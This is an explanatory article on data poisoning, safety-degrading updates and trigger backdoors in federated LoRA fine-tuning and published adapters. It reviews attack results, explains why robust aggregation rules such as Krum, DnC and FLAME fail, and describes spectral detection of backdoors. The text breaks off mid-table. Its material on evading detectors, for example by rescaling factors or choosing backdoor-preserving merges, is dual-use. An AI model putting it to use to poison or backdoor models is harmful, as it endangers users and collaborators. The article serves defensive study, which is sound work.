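# Do LoRA updates reveal or hide malicious training in collaborative fine-tuning?

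## What is a LoRA update, and who can inspect it?

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way to fine-tune a language model with fewer computing resources. Fine-tuning takes a model that already has general abilities and trains it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it gets better at tasks such as answering medical questions or following instructions in Portuguese. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in the model, and a large model has billions of them. LoRA keeps those numbers fixed and trains a few million new ones that are added to the model.

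People who want to improve a model together without handing over their data often exchange only their LoRA updates. A dishonest participant's update therefore carries whatever they put into the training, and it is also the main evidence others have of what they did. Researchers disagree about how good that evidence is.

### Two thin matrices

Most of a language model's parameters sit in weight matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Call one of them W, with d_out rows and d_in columns. Full fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW, and ΔW has as many free entries as W itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues, in *LoRA*, froze W and built the change from two thin matrices instead:

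ΔW = (α/r)BA

A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The trainer picks the rank r, a small number such as 8 or 32, and the constant α scales the update. When an input reaches the layer, A reduces it to r numbers, and B expands those numbers into an output that the model adds to W's output. Any change that fine-tuning makes at this layer must pass through those r numbers, so the composed update ΔW contains at most r independent directions.

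Full fine-tuning of a 4096 × 4096 matrix trains all of its roughly 16.8 million entries. LoRA at rank 8 trains only A and B, which hold 8 × 4096 numbers each. Together that makes 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the file that stores a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Before training, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros. Their product is zero, so the model starts out behaving exactly like the base model, and every later difference comes from training. An adapter (the full set of A and B matrices for a model) is attractive to inspect because its file isolates this change. However, adapters with different numbers can represent the same update. For example, doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves ΔW the same. An inspector who reads A and B separately may therefore see differences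 that disappear when the matrices are multiplied.

### One federated round

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning as a way to train on what people type and photograph on their phones without collecting it, since typed text includes passwords and private messages. Each participant, or client, trains on its own device and sends only the resulting parameters to a central server. *Towards Building the Federated GPT* (Zhang, Vahidian and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to instruction tuning, the kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, and used LoRA to keep the uploads small. It was intended for companies as well as phone users. For example, a pharmaceutical firm's best training examples may describe the composition of new drugs, which the firm will not share.

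A round of federated LoRA goes like this:

1. The server selects some of the clients and broadcasts the current A and B for every adapted layer. The clients already hold the same frozen base model.
2. Each selected client trains A and B on its private examples for a set number of steps.
3. Each client uploads its own versions, A_k and B_k. The examples stay where they are.
4. The server combines the uploads into a new global adapter, and the next round starts from that.

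The usual rule for the last step is federated averaging (FedAvg), which weights each client by its share p_k of the training examples. Zhang and colleagues applied it to the factors separately, so the new A is Σ p_k A_k and the new B is Σ p_k B_k. Other methods exist because the product of these averages generally differs from the average of the clients' products. A server can instead multiply each client's pair first and average the resulting updates. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) does this and then compresses the result back to rank r, because an average of N updates of rank r can have rank as high as N × r. *FedEx-LoRA* (Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma, 2024) averages the factors separately and then adds the difference between the two results to the frozen weights.

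Some protocols send less than both full matrices, which can limit what the server can inspect. *RBLA+* (2026) lists several. In FFA-LoRA, all clients share one frozen A and send only B. The server knows A, so it can still compute every client's ΔW. In FLASC, clients train a dense adapter but send a sparse version of the update. *FedLoVA* (2026) describes FedSA-LoRA, in which clients train both matrices and the server aggregates only A. A server that receives only A cannot reconstruct how the client's model now behaves.

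Honest clients also differ from one another, often by a lot. To imitate a federation, Zhang and colleagues divided a public set of about 15,000 instructions among ten clients, and some clients got no examples of certain task types, such as brainstorming or classification. When clients also differ in language and profession, their updates will point in different directions even if none of them is an attacker. Any detector has to tolerate this variation, which is called client heterogeneity.

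### Finished adapters

In the other form of collaboration, someone trains an adapter and uploads it to a public site, and strangers download it, without rounds or a coordinating server. The main site is Hugging Face, where *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) counted more than 10,000 adapters by January 2024, with over 100,000 downloads. The site has grown a great deal since. Hugging Face (2026) reports 13 million users and more than two million public models in 2025, with users increasingly publishing derivatives of other people's models, including adapters.

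A downloader can load the adapter alongside the base model and remove it later, or permanently add ΔW to W, which produces a model that runs exactly as fast as the original. People also merge adapters, for instance by using W + λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂ with chosen weights λ, hoping to combine their skills. If someone publishes the merged model without the original adapter files, anyone who has the base model can subtract the base weights to recover the total change. They generally cannot recover each adapter's contribution, so an adapter is best inspected before merging.

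### What a malicious participant might train

Attackers differ in what they want the model to do, and three aims come up repeatedly.

The first is to weaken the model's refusals. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of training data. Normal data pairs an ordinary request with an ordinary answer, aligned data pairs a harmful request with a harmless answer such as a refusal, and unaligned data pairs a harmful request with a harmful answer. An update trained on unaligned data is safety-degrading. As a harmless example, suppose an assistant was trained never to give away the ending of a film, and a participant trains on 500 questions about endings, all fully answered. A real attack takes little more effort, because public safety datasets already contain answers that people have labelled unsafe. Ye and colleagues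 also used an off-the-shelf language model to write attack data automatically.

A backdoor, as Sun and colleagues define it, makes a model give the attacker's output when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, and its normal output otherwise. For example, a backdoored recipe assistant might answer sensibly unless the user types "blue teapot", in which case it recommends soup. An attacker who publishes a backdoored adapter has good reason to make it perform well at its advertised task, because people are unlikely to download it otherwise.

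Untargeted poisoning only makes the model worse. The classic method is label flipping, where the attacker marks favourable film reviews as unfavourable and vice versa. Ye and colleagues point out that label flipping is a classification technique and does not transfer directly to instruction tuning, which has no labels to flip. A rough equivalent would be to shuffle the answers so that questions are paired with answers to other questions.

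An attacker with any of these aims can use data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning, which Ye and colleagues study, the attacker runs the ordinary training procedure on bad examples and uploads the result. In model poisoning, the attacker edits the matrices directly and can choose values that take into account how the update will be inspected.

### What each defender can see

A federated server has the most updates to inspect but none of the training data. It can compare clients within a round, and it can compare a client's upload with that client's earlier ones. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten clients over 100 rounds, with three chosen at random each round, so the server received 300 uploads, about 30 per client. Each adapter had 3.41 million trained parameters, for a base model with eight billion. Each selected client took ten training steps per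 round, but in the ordinary protocol the server receives only the adapter weights after the tenth step.

McMahan and colleagues noted that a server does not need to keep updates after applying them, and that it can average them without knowing who sent each one, so clients could upload through an anonymising network. Both practices are good for privacy, but a server that adopted them could not notice that the same client sends odd updates every time.

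Somebody who downloads an adapter has only one finished file, with no earlier versions or other clients' updates to compare it with. Sun and colleagues assume that this defender has only the weights and does not know the training data, the training settings, the trigger or even the task. But the downloader can run the model for as long as they like. Asking it a few hundred harmful questions is a fairly direct way to find out whether the adapter has weakened its refusals. This works much less well for a backdoor, because a tester who does not know the trigger will probably never type it. A federated server could also load each client's upload and test the resulting model, but it would have to do this for every client in every round, which is 300 times in the small simulation above.

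The third defender sees the least, because secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic protocols, lets a server learn only the sum of the clients' uploads. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its upload and the other subtracts. Each upload then looks like noise, but the masks cancel in the sum. This protects privacy, since updates can leak data. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple text model in which the non-zero entries of a client's gradient (the direction in which its data push the parameters) reveal exactly which words the user has typed. They say the sum of many gradients for a dense model, such as a convolutional image network, is a harder target, though attacks are still possible. The masks also hide an attacker's upload, and removing them would weaken the clients' privacy. Secure aggregation also limits how the server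 can combine updates. The server cannot compute the sum of the products from the sum of the A matrices and the sum of the B matrices, so methods that average composed updates from uploaded factors need to see each client's pair.

### Separability

A defender who has individual updates can try to classify each one as benign or malicious from its parameters. Separability is how well a specified classifier does this. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious update a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

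Two of the papers above show why the words "a stated classifier" matter. Ye and colleagues concluded that it is difficult to distinguish benign from malicious clients by model parameters alone. They explained that both kinds of client train the model to do much the same thing, which is to answer in detail without refusing. Tao and colleagues built their data the same way, but found that benign and malicious LoRA updates have distinct patterns that a lightweight classifier can detect.

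Both findings can be right. The defences that failed for Ye and colleagues were mostly general rules for spotting outliers. Krum, for example, keeps the updates closest to the rest and discards a preset number of others, without using any examples of attacks. Tao and colleagues instead trained a probe, a small linear classifier, on updates they had already labelled benign or malicious.

Whether malicious updates are separable from benign ones depends on the rule used to separate them. Suppose each update is a point in two dimensions. The benign points are spread evenly from −100 to 100 along a horizontal line at height 1, and an equal number of malicious points are spread the same way at height −1. A rule that flags points far from the overall average flags both kinds equally often, for an AUROC of 0.5. A rule that classifies points only by whether their height is above or below zero scores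 1.0, but finding that rule takes labelled examples or a lucky guess.

The examples used to train a probe matter as much as its classification rule. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume clients start from the same random A as the updates used to train their probe, and that the probe may do poorly on a different base model. High accuracy on the training updates doesn't by itself show that a probe works. When each update contains more numbers than there are updates, a linear classifier can almost always separate them perfectly, even if the labels are random. A probe therefore has to be tested on updates that weren't used to train it.

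The classifier may be detecting differences other than malice. Tao and colleagues trained the benign updates on two collections of real chatbot conversations, and the malicious ones on a safety dataset and a set of machine-written attacks. Those sources differ in harmfulness, but presumably also in topic, length and style. A high score shows that a probe can tell one pair of sources from the other. Finding out how much of the difference is malice requires further experiments, with benign examples that resemble the attacks in everything except the harm.

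## How much harm can a malicious participant do?

Ye and colleagues showed in 2024 that three malicious clients out of ten can remove most of a language model's refusals and leave it almost as helpful as before. They concluded from these experiments that a server cannot identify attackers from parameters alone. Later work confirmed the damage but found that whether parameters reveal attackers depends heavily on how similar the honest clients are.

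### A few clients are enough

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, each of the ten clients held 500 examples. Honest clients had real chatbot conversations from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, while malicious clients had unsafe answers that either came from BeaverTails, a public human-labelled dataset, or were written by another language model. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked three clients at random and averaged their LoRA updates. The base model, Llama 2 7B, had no safety training, so its refusals presumably came mostly from the honest clients' conversations.

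After training, the researchers gave the model harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. They counted both the answers that contained a refusal phrase and the answers classified as safe by MD-Judge, a language model trained to assess safety. They measured helpfulness on ordinary questions from MT-Bench, scored out of ten.

| Honest data | Malicious data | Refusal phrase | Judged safe | Helpfulness |
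|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | none | 82.9% | 66.2% | 4.19 |
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 49.8% | 26.0% | 4.14 |
| LMSYS-Chat | machine-written | 43.3% | 11.4% | 4.19 |
| WildChat | none | 79.0% | 43.3% | 4.75 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 38.7% | 12.3% | 4.54 |
| WildChat | machine-written | 30.6% | 5.8% | 4.40 |

The paper's abstract reports a 70% reduction in safety, but the largest drop in the paper's results is 54.8 percentage points. That is still a large drop, and a server that tested only helpfulness would probably not detect it. The machine-written attack data did more damage than the human-labelled data, so attackers don't need a good dataset. The attack also worked in larger federations. With 50 or 100 clients, 30% of them malicious, the share of answers judged safe fell from about 55% to about 10%.

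Three in ten is a high proportion of attackers. *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2024) simulated 15 clients, with none, one or five of them malicious. It used four models already trained to refuse harmful requests: Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, Phi-3.5 Mini and Qwen2.5 7B. The honest clients trained on medical exam questions or maths problems, and the malicious ones on unsafe answers from BeaverTails. An OpenAI model judged whether the trained models' answers to harmful requests were harmful.

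Before training, the figure was below 4%. With malicious clients present, it exceeded 70% by round 20 in most LoRA runs. Two other lightweight methods were less vulnerable, typically reaching 40–60%. One, (IA)³, only rescales some of the model's internal values, and the other trains only the normalisation layers. The gap may be due more to the number of trained parameters than to low-rank matrices as such. For Llama 2, LoRA trained 40 million parameters, compared with 0.6 million and 0.3 million for the other two. LoRA was also the only method that improved medical accuracy on all four models.

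One malicious client in 15 can have this much effect because the honest clients probably do little to counteract it, so its small updates add up over the rounds. The honest clients train on medical exam questions, which contain no requests that a model should refuse. Averaging does shrink the attacker's update to a fifteenth in each round if all clients have equal amounts of data. But the clients also trained intensively, taking 50 steps per round at a learning rate 20 times the initial rate that Ye and colleagues used.

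Another experiment by Li and colleagues fits this explanation. Three malicious clients joined nine honest ones for only about the first five rounds, and the rate of harmful answers rose to as much as 57% on one test set and 65% on another. After the attackers left, the rates hardly changed as the honest clients went on training. A server that catches an attacker after a few rounds therefore still has a damaged model.

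### How robust aggregation works

Before anyone attacked LoRA updates, researchers had developed many robust aggregation rules, including Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, FoolsGold, DnC and FLAME. Such rules replace the plain average with a method less sensitive to outliers. These five define outliers differently, and most can perform poorly when honest clients have unusual data.

Suppose seven clients train a film assistant that should never reveal endings. Five honest clients train on English conversations, one honest client trains on Portuguese conversations, and one malicious client trains on spoilers. To simplify the arithmetic, we treat each update as two numbers, which measure how far it pushes the model towards Portuguese and how far towards revealing endings.

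| Client | Portuguese | Endings | Distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| English 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| English 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| English 3 | −2 | 0 | 4.1 |
| English 4 | 0 | 2 | 2.2 |
| English 5 | 0 | −2 | 3.6 |
| Portuguese | 14 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Malicious | 0 | 7 | 6.3 |

The mean is (2, 1), and the Portuguese client's update is almost twice as far from it as the malicious client's. If the server drops the most distant update, it drops an honest one. This slightly strengthens the attack, raising the average push towards revealing endings from 1 to about 1.17, because the server now averages six updates instead of seven.

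Multi-Krum uses distances between clients' updates instead of distances from the mean. The server sets m, the number of malicious clients to tolerate among n. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − m − 2 nearest others, then averages the updates with the lowest totals. (The original Krum keeps only the update with the lowest total.) With m = 1 in the example, the English clients score between 16 and 36, the malicious client 180 and the Portuguese client 740. If the server keeps six updates, it includes the attacker's. Keeping only five excludes the attacker's update but also the Portuguese client's. The rule assumes that honest updates lie close together, which isn't true of an honest client with rare data. It also needs enough honest clients. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives Krum's condition as 2m + 2 < n.

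To compute the trimmed mean, the server sorts the clients' values for each matrix entry separately, discards the k highest and the k lowest, and averages the rest. (The median keeps only the middle value.) With k = 1, the push towards revealing endings falls from 1 to 0.4, so the rule limits this attacker. It also reduces the push towards Portuguese from 2 to 0.4, which the federation presumably wanted to keep. The trimmed mean relies on malicious values being extreme in individual entries. A client that trains in the ordinary way on bad data can have unremarkable values in most of its millions of entries and still do harm through their combination.

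FoolsGold takes almost the opposite approach and penalises clients for being too similar. It targets attackers who register many fake clients with the same goal. The server adds up each client's updates from all rounds so far and compares the directions of these totals using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It then reduces the weight of any client whose total closely matches another's, with an adjustment to protect honest clients that happen to resemble an attacker. FoolsGold has trouble when honest clients have similar data, or when an attacker controls only one client, whose updates have no close match.

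If every update in the example gains a third component of 10, for the shared goal of answering questions about films, this changes the directions of the updates without changing the distances between them. Each English client then has a similarity of 0.98 with another English client, while the malicious client's closest match has a similarity of 0.92, so by this measure the English clients look more like they are colluding than the malicious client does.

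DnC, short for divide-and-conquer, looks for the main way in which clients differ:

1. The server picks a random subset of the parameters and subtracts the clients' mean.
2. It finds the single direction along which the updates vary most.
3. It scores each client by its squared distance from the mean along that direction, and removes the highest scorers. The number removed depends on how many attackers the server expects.
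4. It repeats this with other random subsets, and averages the clients that survive every time.

DnC works if the attackers cause the largest variation. In the film example (with both parameters in the subset), the direction of greatest variation runs almost exactly along the Portuguese axis. The Portuguese client scores about 145, English 3 scores 15, and the malicious client scores 7, so DnC would remove two honest clients before the attacker.

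Fenaux and colleagues summarise FLAME as clustering, clipping and noise. The server groups the updates by direction and keeps a group that contains more than half of the clients. It shortens any kept update that is longer than the median, averages the kept updates, and adds random noise to weaken any remaining backdoor. FLAME assumes that most clients' updates point in roughly the same direction and that attackers' updates point elsewhere. With the third component included, the malicious update is 35 degrees from English 1, and the Portuguese update is 54 degrees from it. Any limit on the angle from English 1 that excludes the attacker therefore also excludes the Portuguese client. If a federation had three equally common languages, there might be no majority group.

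An attacker can also deliberately exploit the rules' tolerance. Fenaux and colleagues argue that any such rule that lets the model learn must also accept a backdoor update that is close enough to the honest ones. They gave attackers full knowledge of the rule and the honest updates, and broke 13 existing defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20. The malicious clients in the language-model experiments had no such knowledge and only trained on bad examples.

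### Did the rules stop the attack?

Ye and colleagues tried Krum, DnC, FoolsGold, the median, the trimmed mean and Residual, which reweights clients by how badly their parameters fit a regression line. None restored much safety. The biggest improvement came from DnC, which in the worst case above raised the share of answers with a refusal phrase from 30.6% to 45.6%, compared with 79.0% for the unattacked model. The abstract understates this improvement, giving a figure of at most 4%. On MD-Judge's stricter measure, no rule raised the score by more than 5.4 points in the ten-client experiments.

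A more varied federation had two clients from each of five datasets, two of which were malicious. The cosine similarities between the clients' updates showed no clear grouping, and Krum gave two of the honest clients a weight of zero.

These failures are only limited evidence against the rules, because the server received just three uploads per round in the main experiment. Krum's condition allows for no attackers among three uploads, since even m = 1 would require more than four. With three malicious clients among ten, a random draw of three contains at least two attackers about 18% of the time. In those rounds the attackers are the majority, so a rule that relies on the majority will favor their uploads.

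Li and colleagues ran a fairer test, in which all 15 clients uploaded in every round and three were malicious, few enough that even Krum's condition would be satisfied. They tested the median, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates), DnC and ClippedClustering, which, like FLAME, shortens long updates and groups clients by the direction of their updates. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that Phi-3.5 Mini answered harmfully after 20 rounds of LoRA training. Before training, the share was 1.3%.

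| Rule | 12 medical clients | 12 maths clients | 6 medical, 6 maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 83.5% | 49.5% | 77.5% |
| Median | 84.5% | 40.5% | 80.0% |
| Geometric median | 83.5% | 46.5% | 76.0% |
| DnC | 1.0% | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0% | 3.0% | 81.0% |

When all the honest clients trained on medical questions, DnC and ClippedClustering stopped the attack almost completely without using any labelled attacks. So malicious LoRA updates can be quite easy to separate from honest ones, and Ye and colleagues' conclusion was too general.

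When half of the honest clients switched to maths, both rules failed. Li and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of data. As the film example suggests, the mixture could cause the failure by making the difference between medicine and maths the largest one between clients. A real federation of hospitals, schools and law firms would probably have more varied data than these two subjects.

However, client heterogeneity can't explain all the results in the table. DnC also failed when all twelve honest clients trained on maths, where it did much worse (85.5%) than plain averaging (49.5%). DnC may have discarded honest updates and so increased the attackers' share of the average, but the scores don't show which clients it removed. The table also gives one figure per setting, with no range, so it's unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

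Unlike these rules, the trained probe of Tao and colleagues doesn't need the honest clients to agree with one another. But if the attacker spreads the bad examples thinly over many otherwise honest clients, no client stands out as the culprit for either kind of defence to find.

### Repairing the model afterwards

Because the rules failed, Ye and colleagues proposed a defence that does not try to identify attackers. The server averages all the updates as usual. After the last round, it fine-tunes the global adapter for 500 steps on 1,000 examples of its own, which pair harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers. They compared three sources for the examples: existing datasets, a separate language model, and the damaged model itself, prompted with a reminder that the harmful questions were dangerous.

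The separate model worked best. Across the four attacks in the first table, it raised the share of answers judged safe from 6–26% to 73–84%, which is higher than without any attack, while helpfulness changed by +0.09 to −0.27 marks. The damaged model's own examples raised safety to 58–73% and reduced helpfulness somewhat more. Existing datasets raised safety to only 13–44%. The aggregation rule the server had used beforehand made little difference. In the setting where the researchers compared the rules, safety after the repair was 82–88% for all of them.

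A server can apply this repair without knowing whether an attack took place. In a federation where all clients were honest and trained on WildChat, it raised the share of responses judged safe from 43% to 75%.

Repair reduced performance more in Li and colleagues' experiments. Adding three clients with safety conversations for the last few rounds brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%, but Llama 3.2 3B lost up to 3% in accuracy on medical questions and 20% on maths. One likely reason is that their repair data consisted of conversations about harmlessness, whereas Ye and colleagues mixed in ordinary questions. The two teams also measured usefulness differently, and a model could lose a good deal of mathematical skill without doing much worse in general conversation.

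Both teams tested attacks that weaken refusals in general. A backdoor is harder to repair this way, because the server doesn't know the trigger and can't include it in the repair data.

### Backdoors in merged adapters

An attacker who publishes a finished adapter doesn't have their update averaged with those of honest clients, but a useful adapter takes effort to make. In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) investigated whether an attacker could avoid most of that effort by training one backdoor adapter, merging it into other people's useful adapters without further training, and publishing the results.

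The researchers tested backdoors with three aims: to make the model comply with harmful requests, respond negatively, or refuse ordinary requests. The following results are for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the merging method they recommend as hardest to flag.

| Task | Clean adapter's score | Score after merging | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense reasoning | 87.5 | 84.7 | 95.8% |
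| Medical exam questions | 65.0 | 62.5 | 98.1% |
| Short programming problems | 43.7 | 34.0 | 99.6% |

Without an adapter, the model scored 70.4 on common-sense reasoning. A downloader who tried the backdoored version would therefore see an improvement of about 14 points and have no reason to complain. The programming adapter lost more than a fifth of its score, which a careful user might notice if they could compare it with the original.

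Backdoors survive some merges better than others. When Liu and colleagues used the simplest merging method on the common-sense adapters, the backdoor worked only 55% of the time. With another base model, Mistral 7B, and a different kind of trigger, the backdoor merged by the recommended method worked 73% of the time on the same task, but more than 99% of the time on the other two.

In these experiments the attacker does the merging and can choose a method that preserves the backdoor. Someone who downloads an infected adapter and merges it with a clean one may use a different method. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the project, tested this case on Llama 2 7B with a backdoor that inserted one company's name into answers about another. The backdoor worked 92.5% of the time in an infected maths adapter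 and 80% of the time after a simple merge with a clean coding adapter. When the coding adapter was the infected one, merging reduced the rate from 85% to 55%, which is still far too high for the merged adapter to be safe.

*LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found similar evidence in image classifiers by merging one malicious model with five honest ones. An existing attack succeeded about 98% of the time when the attacker used full fine-tuning, but only 30–59% of the time with LoRA, perhaps because LoRA changed the weights much less. Modifying the malicious model's weights before uploading it raised the success rate to 71–100%, depending on the merging method and the datasets. The honest participants used full fine-tuning in those tests, and when they used LoRA too, the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time.

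## Why would harmful data leave a mark in the low-rank matrices?

LoRA matrices change only in response to training examples, so they have to reflect those examples somehow. The algebra of the first training step shows that they capture the direction in which the data push the full weight matrix, compressed by the random matrix A. This holds for any data, so the algebra alone can't show whether harmful data leave a mark that harmless data don't.

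### The first training step

Let G be the gradient of the loss (the training error) with respect to the full weight matrix. It has the same shape as W, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that entry of W rises. Full fine-tuning by plain gradient descent subtracts ηG from W, where η is the learning rate. LoRA leaves W alone and needs gradients for its two factors. With c = α/r, the chain rule gives:

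gradient for B = c G Aᵀ

gradient for A = c Bᵀ G

B starts at zero, so the gradient for A is zero and A does not move in the first step. B moves from zero to −ηcGAᵀ. The composed update after one step is therefore:

ΔW = −ηc² G AᵀA

*FLORA* (Hao, Cao and Mou, 2024) describes this as compression followed by decompression. Multiplying G by Aᵀ reduces each row from d_in numbers to r, and multiplying the result by A expands each row back to d_in. In a layer with 4096 inputs, rank 8 compresses each row to eight numbers.

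For later steps, *LoRA-GA²* (He and Fan, 2026) proves that the formula stays exact if A is frozen and G is replaced by the sum of the gradients from all steps. This covers FFA-LoRA, where clients train only B. If both factors are trained, the formula is still a good approximation for a short run with a small learning rate. Hao and colleagues checked this on a small image classifier, where training B alone gave almost the same learning curve as ordinary LoRA. A language model trained for thousands of steps could behave quite differently.

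For a suitably scaled random A, He and Fan show that the reconstructed gradient is correct on average, but its expected squared error is (d_in + 1)/r times the squared size of G. With 4096 inputs and rank 8, that factor is about 512, so nobody can recover G accurately from the update. The compression preserves the lengths of G's rows better. If A's entries are Gaussian, the squared length of a compressed row has a standard deviation of 50% of the true value at rank 8, and 25% at rank 32. An adapter contains many such matrices, so some of these errors should average out when a defender compares whole adapters.

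### Why a shared starting point matters

Two clients' B matrices are comparable only if the clients started from the same A. Suppose W has one row and two columns, the rank is 1, and three clients have identical data with G = (2, 1). Leaving out the constants, their first steps are:

| Starting A | Change in B | Composed update |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −2 | (−2, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | +2 | (−2, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, −1) |

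The first two clients have opposite B matrices but the same composed update. The third client's composed update is perpendicular to theirs, so multiplying the factors together solves only part of the problem. In a layer with 4096 inputs, if two clients have identical data but independently drawn A matrices, their composed updates after one step would typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero.

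The output side is easier to compare because the columns of the first B are combinations of the columns of G, whatever A is. *LoRA-One* (2025) proves that, in a linear model, B also stays within the gradient's main output directions in later steps.

Clients in a federated round start from the same matrices, so the server can compare their updates by subtracting the matrices it broadcast. This still works from the second round onwards, when B is no longer zero and A moves as well. A server that receives only A, as in FedSA-LoRA, would get no information from the very first training step, because that step leaves A unchanged. People who publish finished adapters independently usually start from different random matrices, so comparing their raw entries makes little sense.

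These derivations assume plain gradient descent, but people usually fine-tune language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam divides each entry's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. On the first step this cancels the size almost completely, so every entry of B with a non-negligible gradient moves up or down by about η. After that step, the signs of the entries still carry information about the data, but the length of B carries hardly any. Over later steps, entries whose gradients keep the same sign move further than those whose gradients keep changing sign. An update trained with Adam therefore reflects the consistency of each entry's gradients as well as their size.

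### Many examples, few directions

The gradient G is a sum over the tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data:

G = Σ δₜxₜᵀ

Here xₜ is the layer's input vector at token t, and δₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at that token. Each term is an outer product, a matrix that links one input direction to one output direction. The cosine similarity between two terms is the cosine similarity of their inputs times that of their output gradients. If the inputs have a similarity of 0.5 and the output gradients have a similarity of 0.9, the terms have a similarity of 0.45.

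When a malicious client trains the film assistant to reveal endings, the questions are about different films, so the inputs vary, but every answer begins by complying instead of refusing. If all the output gradients pointed along one direction u, G would have only that output direction, however many films the data covered. If the inputs were also similar, the terms would reinforce one another. A hundred identical terms of length 1 add up to a length of 100, while a hundred perpendicular ones add up to only 10.

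The terms also differ in size. At the model's final output, the gradient for the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If a model that reliably refuses gives "Sure" a probability of 1%, training it to say "Sure" produces a gradient of −0.99. A token the model already gives a probability of 90% produces only −0.1. So data that contradict the model's current behaviour produce the largest terms. This may be one reason the attacks of Ye and colleagues were hard to spot, since their base model had no safety training for the unsafe answers to contradict.

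Ordinary narrow tasks can have the same structure. A client might train a recipe assistant to end every answer with "Enjoy your meal!", or to reply only in a particular data format. In either case, the training examples share an output behaviour that the base model doesn't expect. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) analyses the first LoRA step in classification by treating each class as an average input and an average output gradient, plus noise. If the input noise and gradient noise are unrelated, they cancel over many examples and each class contributes roughly one outer product. A film-review classifier has two classes, so its gradient could be very concentrated even when the client has no malicious intent.

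### One behaviour, many pairs of matrices

Doubling B and halving A leaves the composed update unchanged, and this is one case of a much larger freedom. For any invertible r × r matrix M:

BA = (BM)(M⁻¹A)

At rank 8, M contains 64 numbers, which an attacker could choose separately for every layer. M can rescale, reorder or mix the columns of B without changing the model's behavior. A defender who flags clients with a large B would flag a client that multiplied B by ten and divided A by ten, but would miss an attacker who did the reverse.

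M isn't arbitrary in honest training. Clients that start from the same factors and follow the same procedure end up with factors in comparable coordinates, so a probe trained on raw entries can work in a federation. But a defender can't rely on this if clients edit their matrices before uploading them.

The singular values of ΔW don't depend on M. Any update of rank r can be written as:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

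Each term takes the part of the input along vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and sends it out along uᵢ. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions. By convention, σ₁ is the largest singular value. To save computation, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce the two factors to an r × r matrix with the same non-zero singular values. At rank 16, they decompose a 16 × 16 matrix instead of one that may have millions of entries.

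They summarise the singular values with four spectral features. The table gives these features for two made-up updates, where pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσ is each singular value's share of the total and logarithms are natural.

| Feature | Formula | (4, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 4 | 2 |
| Frobenius norm | √(Σσ²) | 4.36 | 4 |
| Concentration | σ₁/Σσ | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Spectral entropy | −Σ p log p | 1.15 | 1.39 |

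The Frobenius norm, which measures overall size, is nearly the same for both updates. Concentration and entropy describe how each update is spread across directions. The first update puts more than half of its total into one direction, while the second spreads it evenly and so has the highest entropy possible for four values. The "effective rank" used by He and Fan, which is e raised to the entropy, comes to 3.2 directions for the first update and 4 for the second.

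Doubling ΔW doubles the first two features but does not change the other two. An attacker who scales an update down can therefore make it look smaller but not less concentrated. The adapter's rank r also matters, because concentration cannot fall below 1/r and entropy cannot exceed log r. A detector that compared a rank-8 adapter with a rank-32 adapter on these features might only be detecting the difference in rank.

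Singular values also leave out what the directions mean. An update that teaches a model Portuguese and one that teaches it to reveal endings could have identical singular values. Raw factors keep this information, but comparing them requires adapters with a shared starting point. Spectral features don't have this requirement, so they can be used to compare adapters from unrelated contributors.

### Would a backdoor stand out?

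Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues hypothesize that a backdoor is concentrated in a few directions of the update. If the trigger "blue teapot" always leads to soup, the backdoored examples should push the weights in much the same direction, while ordinary examples push them in many.

A simple model shows when this could work. Suppose a client has 1,000 examples, each contributing an outer product of length 1, and trains at rank 8. The ordinary examples have perpendicular output directions, and A spreads their inputs evenly over its eight numbers. The backdoored examples are all identical, and perpendicular to the rest on the output side. After one step of plain gradient descent, the relative sizes of the singular values are:

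| Backdoored examples | Largest value | Each other value | Concentration |
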